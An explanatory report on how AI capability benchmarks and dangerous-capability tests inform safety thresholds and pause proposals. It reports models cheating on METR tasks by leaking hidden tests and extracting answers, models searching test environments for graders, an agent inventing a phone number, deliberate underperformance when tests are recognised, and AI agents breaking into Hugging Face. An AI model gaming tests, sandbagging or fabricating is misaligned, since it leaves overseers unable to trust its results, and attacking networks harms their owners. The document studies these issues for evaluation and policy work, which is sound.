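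Faulty questions can also put a score on the wrong side of a threshold. SWE-bench Verified gives models 500 real software problems to fix and checks each fix by running tests on the code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models failed most often. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which rates the benchmark as flawed, reports the audit's finding that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

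That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote a correct fix every time could score as low as 84%. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a model might score above 84% partly because it had memorized the code that the tests require. A trigger of 90% could therefore miss a model that is better at programming and be set off by a weaker one that has memorized more of the answers.

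### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to make scores easier to interpret by expressing them as human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

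The estimate takes several steps, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. Skilled people first do the tasks while METR records their times. METR then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

```
p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log₂(h / t)))
```

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. With invented values of h = 8 hours and b = 0.7, the model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which would be two hours for this model and is the figure to use when reliability matters.

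*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

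The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Cotra, who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for the long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. She puts the horizon of the previous model, Opus 4.5, at about five hours, which is roughly the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. We can therefore conclude from the data that Opus 4.6 was probably better, but we can say little about how much better.

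METR put the horizon of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least 16 hours", which is only a lower bound.

### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its practice submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

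METR gives three estimates, which differ only in what it did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far above the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared. Someone who wanted to halt development at a two-month horizon, about 350 working hours, could not tell from these numbers whether the model had reached that horizon.

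There are reasonable arguments for more than one way of counting attempts in which a model cheats. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a failure seems right for predicting useful work. But finding a flaw in a test is a skill that an evaluator worried about break-ins would want to record. METR also notes that the instructions in its harness may affect how often a model cheats. A rule based on time horizons would have to specify how to count such attempts before anyone knew which model would trigger it.

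### METR's newer tests

For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten working days. In one, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. Another tested conceptual reasoning using arguments that people had rated. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to establish whether the model had crossed any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

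METR updated its time-horizon chart in November 2026. Its post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

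This supports an objection that critics had made to the earlier chart. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too artificial to provide much evidence about real jobs. A computer can score all of them, they involve no other people or agents, and few of them penalize mistakes. He also says that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people whom METR's staff knew.

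OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from real work. It estimates that by October the company's agents could complete without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These figures put the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research at under four hours, well below the lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

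Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right that the chart overstates AI's current ability. His claim that the gap is growing is less convincing, because a success rate that doubles in seven months is rising fairly fast. OpenAI's figures also have a weakness that METR's don't, because they rest on the company's own estimates and no outsider can rerun the tasks.

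### Harder tests

Researchers usually respond to a saturated benchmark by building a harder one. Kapoor and colleagues list five popular benchmarks that got successors within two years, including SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and METR's time-horizon suite. Several of the successors are already nearly saturated.

A new test can separate models again, but a threshold set on the old test doesn't carry over to it. Nobody knows in advance what score on ARC-AGI-3 corresponds to 85% on ARC-AGI-1. To keep a trigger in place, developers would have to run both tests on the same models while the old one still separates them, then use those results to choose the new threshold. They have little time to do this if scores rise through most of the scale within six months.

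Another option is a task with no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget. METR tried this metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

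METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. This measure can keep rising for as long as anyone can speed up the training, but so far it covers only one task. METR's estimate of the human cost is also very uncertain, because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimate of the work involved.

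### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose a different kind of test, the open-world evaluation. Researchers give an agent one long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and let people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. They then read the record of what the agent did instead of reducing it to a score. In one earlier example, agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run, at a cost of about $20,000.

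The iPhone app test shows what such a record adds. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a simple breathing-exercise app and submit it to Apple. The test cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. The rest went on checking for Apple's decision over ten days. Besides helping with the lost login details, people stepped in four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash. A standard benchmark could easily have counted those four cases as failures by the agent.

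The record also showed problems that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing.

An open-world evaluation is good evidence that something is possible. One success shows that an agent can publish an app, and Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before releasing their findings so that it could prepare for a flood of automated submissions. But one success doesn't show how often an agent would succeed. With only one run per model, luck could easily outweigh a real difference between two models. A repeat a year later would not be comparable, because the agent could find more help online. Experts also need a lot of time to read the records of a run, and they may still miss things.

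Because of these limits, open-world evaluations are a poor source of numerical triggers, but they can show developers what to prepare for. Developers may have little choice but to use them as models saturate other evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations".

### How a model solves the easy questions

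When two models both answer a question correctly, one may solve it directly while the other tries several wrong approaches first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether such differences reveal how capable a model is once its score no longer does.

The researchers recreated saturation from past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. If the three best models from one half-year all solved a question, it counted as saturated for models released in the next. The researchers estimated each new model's true ability from the remaining, harder questions, using a statistical method that accounts for each question's difficulty. They then tested whether that ability could be predicted from only the transcripts of saturated questions that the new model had answered correctly. These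 transcripts are full records of the model's reasoning, messages and use of tools.

In the best method, another AI model compared two transcripts at a time and judged which one came from the more capable model. Over 16 new models, its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. But the baseline was easy to beat because it assumed that every new model was as capable as the average model from the previous half-year. A forecast that extended the recent trend would have been a harder test.

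The results were strongest in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. In science and mathematics, the improvement was not statistically significant. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts made the error three to four times as large in every field except mathematics. This is a problem for outside evaluators, because companies often hide their models' reasoning. Even without the reasoning, though, the method beat the baseline in coding for all six closed models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

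The method failed badly on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies began to release many more of these models in early 2025. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of all five reasoning models in the test. The average squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judges roughly halved the error. Failing on a new kind of model is especially serious for a safety trigger, because developers are least able to guess such a model's abilities from its predecessors.

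## How well do scores on dangerous-capability tests predict real harm?

Developers also test models for abilities that worry them, such as advising on work with viruses or breaking into computer networks. These scores are good triggers only if high-scoring models can do more damage, or help people do more, than low-scoring ones. In biology, models beat experts on written tests well before anyone could show that they helped novices much in a laboratory. In computer security, real break-ins followed the test results within months.

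### The Virology Capabilities Test

Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions in this test, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. They left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for marking every correct statement and no incorrect one. Guessing rarely works because, if at least one statement is correct, four statements allow 15 possible answers and ten allow 1,023.

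In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on the 107 questions that don't need images. GLM-5.2 got 56.4% right, Inkling 1T 55.5% and Reflection's own model, Beam, 52%, compared with 21.1% for experts.

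The all-or-nothing scoring makes this gap look larger than it is. If every question had five statements and test-takers judged each one independently, the experts' 21.1% would correspond to judging about 73% of statements correctly, and GLM-5.2's 56.4% to about 89%. The model is still well ahead, but advice that is wrong in one statement out of nine can easily spoil a procedure with dozens of steps.

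Reflection AI also ran a newer test about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, against a human reference of 31%. A trigger of "better than experts" would have gone off for all of them, so it could not have helped a developer decide which model needed more protection. METR's post makes the same point about most biology benchmarks. Companies could use the scores to help rule out danger while models did worse than experts, but they no longer can.

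A model's rank on the written tests also did not predict its rank on longer tasks. Beam came first on the pathogen test but eleventh out of 13 on two tasks in which models worked as agents with software tools. One task was to divide a DNA sequence into fragments that a laboratory could reassemble, and the other was to get a DNA order past suppliers' safety screening.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

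*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that do well on such questions help people do the work. The researchers chose the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the trial is an unusually direct check on that test.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models.

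Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

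| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence: researchers' assumption beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence: forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence: result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Keeping cells alive: result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Almost everyone failed, with or without a model. The difference between the groups in keeping cells alive fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. People with models also got started more often, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached that step.

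### What the trial can and cannot exclude

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect if models doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73% chance if models tripled them. The researchers assumed completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, which is nearly a tripling of the odds. The result is therefore fair evidence against an effect that large, but weak evidence against a doubling.

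The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI models multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, about 28% would complete it with an AI model, and anything from 15% to 52% is plausible. The results are consistent with no benefit, although the researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is less convincing than the comparison they registered in advance.

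A tenfold uplift is therefore very unlikely for these models and these users. The trial is much weaker evidence about other users. Half of the participants came from biological fields, but the researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in techniques such as cell culture. More experienced people can ask better questions and notice bad answers. The trial also didn't cover teams of experts working on something new. It left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show how many novices would succeed from scratch or how much a model would help with those steps.

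METR's post, which one of the trial's co-authors wrote, calls the result reassuring but warns against relying on it alone. Most experts and forecasters had expected a larger effect, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. But many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

### Why good answers did not lead to good results

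One explanation is tacit knowledge, know-how people pick up by doing something or watching others do it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if the hard part was seeing what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, raises a related problem. Existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while people in a laboratory must interpret failed experiments and unclear pictures.

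Novices may also struggle to get answers from a model. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter or may fail to notice a wrong answer, like the volunteers who described medical symptoms to models in Bean and colleagues' study. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image. But those who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly better at keeping cells alive, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

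Hong and colleagues also found that the models frequently recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with models submitted their first orders sooner, but they asked for the correct materials about as often as people without them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' transcripts in November 2026 and concluded that the models' frequent incorrect advice was a barrier in addition to tacit knowledge. They report that 2026 models give more accurate advice.

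If novices failed mainly because they lacked hands-on practice, better models will increase uplift only slowly. If they failed because models told them to order the wrong materials, uplift could rise quickly even if the users are no more skilled. The reanalysis makes the second possibility more likely than it seemed in February, but novices who get accurate advice may still fail to complete the experiment. Only another laboratory trial could show whether more of them now succeed.

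### Newer and cheaper uplift studies

Uplift looks much larger when the whole task takes place on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, discusses the laboratory trial alongside a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Although the 4.16 measures accuracy on questions and the laboratory trial's 1.42 measures completion of physical tasks, the contrast fits the idea that most of the help is lost in laboratory work.

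Before releasing Beam, Reflection AI gave twenty people without scientific training five hours each to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with help from either Beam or another open-weight model, Kimi K3. They had no laboratory, and an expert graded only their plans. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

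The trial can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 offers material uplift to novices. Every participant used a model, so there was no baseline from which to measure uplift. Even if all ten users of a model had failed, the true success rate could easily be 20%. The comparison between the models is also hard to interpret, because Beam refuses far more high-risk biology requests than Kimi K3 does. Beam's users may have scored lower because of those refusals, which anyone who downloads the weights can train away.

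Larger trials cost more, but not enormously more, than most companies are used to spending on a test. METR's post puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. Time and staff were bigger obstacles. Four people worked on the trial full-time for over a year, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The post suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model.

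### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a more realistic cybersecurity test. The test uses a simulated network called "The Last Ones", and the attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Completing a long chain of steps is much harder than completing each step separately. A model with a 90% chance of completing each step, and no second tries, would finish a 32-step attack only about 3% of the time. This is why a model can do very well on short security puzzles and still fail at an attack.

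AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack on the simulated network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the attack on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

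Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three successes and six could be due to chance. But a low rate may be enough for an attacker. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which is true in AISI's simulation but often not in a real network. The simulated networks have no staff defending them and lack common defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but says it cannot tell whether the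 model could attack well-defended ones.

In July 2026, three months after AISI's first report, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's August investigation. AI had already played a smaller part in real attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published that February, cites analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in their operations. A developer that waited for a model to finish all 32 steps would have acted before the July break-in but after this earlier misuse had begun.

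### Why the two fields differ

A model can act directly on a real computer network, as it does on the simulated one in AISI's test, so a model that finishes the test has done much of what a real attack requires. But the Virology Capabilities Test tests a model's advice, and someone still has to understand that advice, obtain the materials and do the work by hand.

The July break-in is weaker evidence for AISI's test than the timing may suggest. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, while the first model to finish the simulation was Anthropic's. Nobody has compared the scores of a large group of models with which ones later broke into real systems. A single case shows that 2026 models could break into some real targets, but not that models with higher scores do so more often.

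The difference between the fields may also shrink as laboratories automate. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had models write code for a liquid-handling robot, among other tasks. In three laboratory experiments, the robot followed scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and correctly assembled DNA. Every model tested also beat the median human expert on all three computer-based tasks. A lack of manual skill would be less of an obstacle for someone with access to such a robot, so test scores might predict real results better than they did for the 153 novices.

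### When testers don't get the best out of a model

A score can also be too low, most often because of weak elicitation. When AISI tracks progress on its short security tasks, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) per task. AISI says that this limit and its simple harness understate what models can do. It keeps the limit because the newest models otherwise succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with the limit, and without it also solved the sixth every time.

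AISI allows 100 million tokens on the simulated networks. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so it would probably have done better with more. As with the two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, the less restricted result is more relevant for deciding on safeguards.

Extra attempts and small hints can make a similar difference. In Reflection AI's test of DNA screening, Beam averaged 27.9%, but it scored 51.6% when only its best of three attempts on each sequence counted. The higher number matters for an attacker who could tell which attempt was best. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents records from real laboratories and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents met only about 41% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the knowledge they needed but had not applied it. The benchmark has just 20 tasks, and its creators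 work for a company in the field, so the exact figure matters less than the effect of the hints.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave more safely than it would with real users, or deliberately do worse at a task that would reveal a dangerous ability. More effort at elicitation fixes low scores caused by poor testing methods, but may not help if the model is underperforming on purpose.

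Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. They warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Reflection AI found a mild form of this behaviour when it read the records of its DNA-design test. Several models discussed how the test might grade them. Beam and Inkling 1T also searched their test environment for grading files or hidden instructions, but found nothing useful. GLM-5.2 hardly mentioned grading and didn't search, yet it and Inkling 1T both solved every task. So looking for the grader neither helped nor clearly hurt in this test. These models were trying to score well. The records show that some models think about being tested, which they would have to do to hold back, but the records are not evidence that any model held back.

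### Reading a high score and a low score

A high score should worry a developer more when less would still have to happen before anyone came to harm. A model that beats experts on virology questions has removed one of several obstacles, and by late 2026 so many models had done so that the result hardly distinguishes them. The virology result is a good reason to run a trial with people. Because such a trial takes months, the result is also a reason to build safeguards in the meantime, as METR recommends in its post. A model that finishes AISI's simulated attack has far fewer obstacles left, so the case for restricting access based on that result alone is stronger.

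A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to elicit the model's abilities and the model didn't hold back. In the invented rule-out test from the beginning, a fail lowered the chance that a model had a dangerous ability from 10% to about 0.2%. If one in five models with the ability recognised the test and failed it on purpose, a fail would lower the chance only to about 3.7%, roughly twenty times the original 0.2%. Weak elicitation would have the same effect if it made one in five capable models fail.

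Low results also go out of date. The 153 novices used models from mid-2025, and companies released four new frontier models before the trial ended.

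## Why fix a score in advance, and what goes wrong when it becomes a rule?

Because scores can mislead in many ways, a developer might prefer to judge each model once it is finished. Supporters of a fixed score want developers to choose it earlier, when it is easier to be strict. By the time a model is finished, the company has spent the money, customers are waiting and rivals are close behind.

### Proposals to stop at a set score

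In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Some people who shared its worries preferred a conditional pause, which begins only when tests show a model is too risky and ends only when the developer has shown it can prevent the harm. One version relied on tests by METR, then called ARC Evals, which measured whether a model could survive on its own by acquiring resources, copying itself and dealing with unexpected problems. A developer would pause when its model could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability.

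That trigger leaves some room for error. Suppose there are ten subtasks and a model only just meets the standard, so it can do eight of them 80% of the time each. Without retries, it would complete those eight in a row only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), and it would still have to do the other two.

In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, extended the idea from one developer to the whole industry. Their scheme has five steps:

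1. Developers or auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model turns out to have one, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed the tests, makes it safer and adds controls.
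5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the threshold for resuming might be stricter than the one for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. They don't propose a score for either, and they leave open how similar two models must be for one to halt the other. They do compare four ways to run the scheme:

| Version | Who checks that developers comply | Who decides when work resumes |
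|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | The other developers | The developers together |
| One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

They think the shared auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable, and that the law should eventually require pauses. They acknowledge that the benefits are only plausible, because nobody has tried the scheme.

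*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more specific threshold, a halt when a model's 50% time horizon on METR's tests reaches two months. An independent body would do the evaluation. The post justifies this figure as about the time a good researcher without AI takes to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would accept.

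The post is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build their successors with little human help. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear research on controlling models would fall behind once this process sped up everything else.

### The dispute over OpenAI's threshold

The two-month limit would replace the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches that threshold if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". It also reaches it if it speeds up OpenAI's progress enough that an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 (four weeks, for example), "sustainably for several months". OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

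The LessWrong post argues that this halt would come too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI could make six such improvements, at four weeks each, before it had to stop. At the 2024 pace, six months of this progress would have taken two and a half years (the post rounds this to about three). The post notes that Anthropic used a doubling of the pace rather than a fivefold increase.

The post also calls the threshold unmeasurable, because the framework doesn't define an equivalent improvement, a superhuman research scientist or "several months". Progress in training methods is hard to measure even where researchers have the best data. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate whose 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range.

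The complaint about timing is mostly fair. OpenAI's earlier "High" threshold only requires stronger security. A model reaches it when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for models it forecasts will become Critical, but it doesn't promise to halt their development.

The complaint about measurement also applies to the two-month proposal, because METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. An independent evaluator would still have to choose an estimate, though it would be less tempted than OpenAI to choose the convenient one.

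### Deciding before there is money at stake

OpenAI published its first thresholds in December 2023, "well before" its models came near them. At that stage, a company can decide which abilities would worry it without knowing which product that will delay. Once it has a model that could replace skilled workers, stopping means a sure loss while the danger of going on is uncertain, so its people have a strong reason to persuade themselves that the danger is small.

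But a company that writes its own threshold can also rewrite it. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The second version dropped the category. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that society as a whole had to deal with much of the problem. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, arguing that the need for wider action doesn't relieve OpenAI of its own responsibility.

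In 2025, OpenAI expected to revise the framework again before any model became Critical. In August 2026, when OpenAI thought a model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it announced further changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Some revisions to thresholds are improvements, because people know more about models now than in 2023. Publishing the original threshold makes the other revisions harder to make unnoticed or unexplained. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had removed its persuasion threshold, and OpenAI had to give a reason, which they could then criticize. A developer that decides case by case never has to explain such a change. Still, publication only makes abandoning a threshold more embarrassing. A threshold is binding only if it is set in a contract or law that the developer can't change alone.

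### A deadline for safety work

A threshold can help safety staff get resources before a dangerous model exists. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Google. In spring 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning score for help with cyberattacks. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the threshold itself, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began preparing a response plan.

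The difficulty is that a score gives a deadline without a date. If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time left before a limit is:

```
T = d · log₂(H / h)
```

Here h is the current time horizon, H is the limit and d is the doubling time. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the two-month proposal assumes, and a limit of about 350 working hours (two months), METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol give very different answers:

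| Estimated time horizon | Time left before the halt |
|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 17 months |
| 71 hours | 8 months |
| over 270 hours | under 6 weeks |

The hoped-for time in the post was roughly two years. A safety team could plan for the shortest of these times, but would then have to drop other work for a deadline that might be more than a year away.

The team would also need to know what to have ready. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds, and the two-month proposal makes the same criticism. In principle, this gap should worry OpenAI's managers more than anyone, because the framework's halt lasts until the company has specified the safeguards. But it will worry them only if they expect the company to keep its promise to halt.

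### A result that outsiders can check

Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of whether their products are safe. A number makes outside checks easier because evaluators can run the same test and compare results, even if they define "dangerous" differently. According to the LessWrong post, outside groups had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber abilities and for deliberate underperformance, but none had tested it for self-improvement.

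But a published score is not enough for such a check. Evaluators need the model, the harness and the records of each attempt, and they need to know that they tested the right model. Alaga and Schuett note that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the version of GPT-4 that auditors tested differed from the one the company released. Developers also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or create another opportunity for theft.

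Some of these problems have technical solutions. An auditor can compute a hash of the model's weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if any weight did, and the company that runs the computers can confirm that the released model has the same hash. Or the auditor can put the same secret questions to the tested and released models and compare the answers. Auditors could inspect the weights in a guarded room without a network connection. Developers often update models after release, so these checks would have to be repeated.

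None of this shows that the auditors tried hard enough to elicit a dangerous ability. One suggestion from the 2023 debate is to have at least three auditors test each model and to pay them according to how much performance they elicit. That would reverse the usual incentive, since auditors have a reason not to find anything when the developer hires them and can replace them.

### A limit that rivals can share

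On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI wants the whole industry to adopt such limits, and cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its own training in September as a reason, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). If everyone stops at the same point, a cautious developer does not fall behind a reckless one. Rivals may also accept a future limit more readily than an immediate ban, because they would not have to give up anything they are already doing.

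OpenAI's framework shows how a threshold can weaken without such an agreement. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first confirm what the rival did and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, a reckless company's release could lead a more careful company to lower its standard.

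Competition law is an obstacle to a shared limit. Companies that agree to restrict what they develop may break Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty or the Sherman Act in the United States, where a court may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make separate promises without discussing them, or that an auditor pass on the test results so that the companies don't need to talk to each other. They think this would reduce the legal risk, but they are not antitrust specialists and recommend that developers get legal advice.

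A common limit could also give companies new ways to cheat. A company that has fallen behind might welcome a pause to catch up, while the leader might dishonestly trigger one to hold back its rivals. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent tests and whistleblower protection to guard against this.

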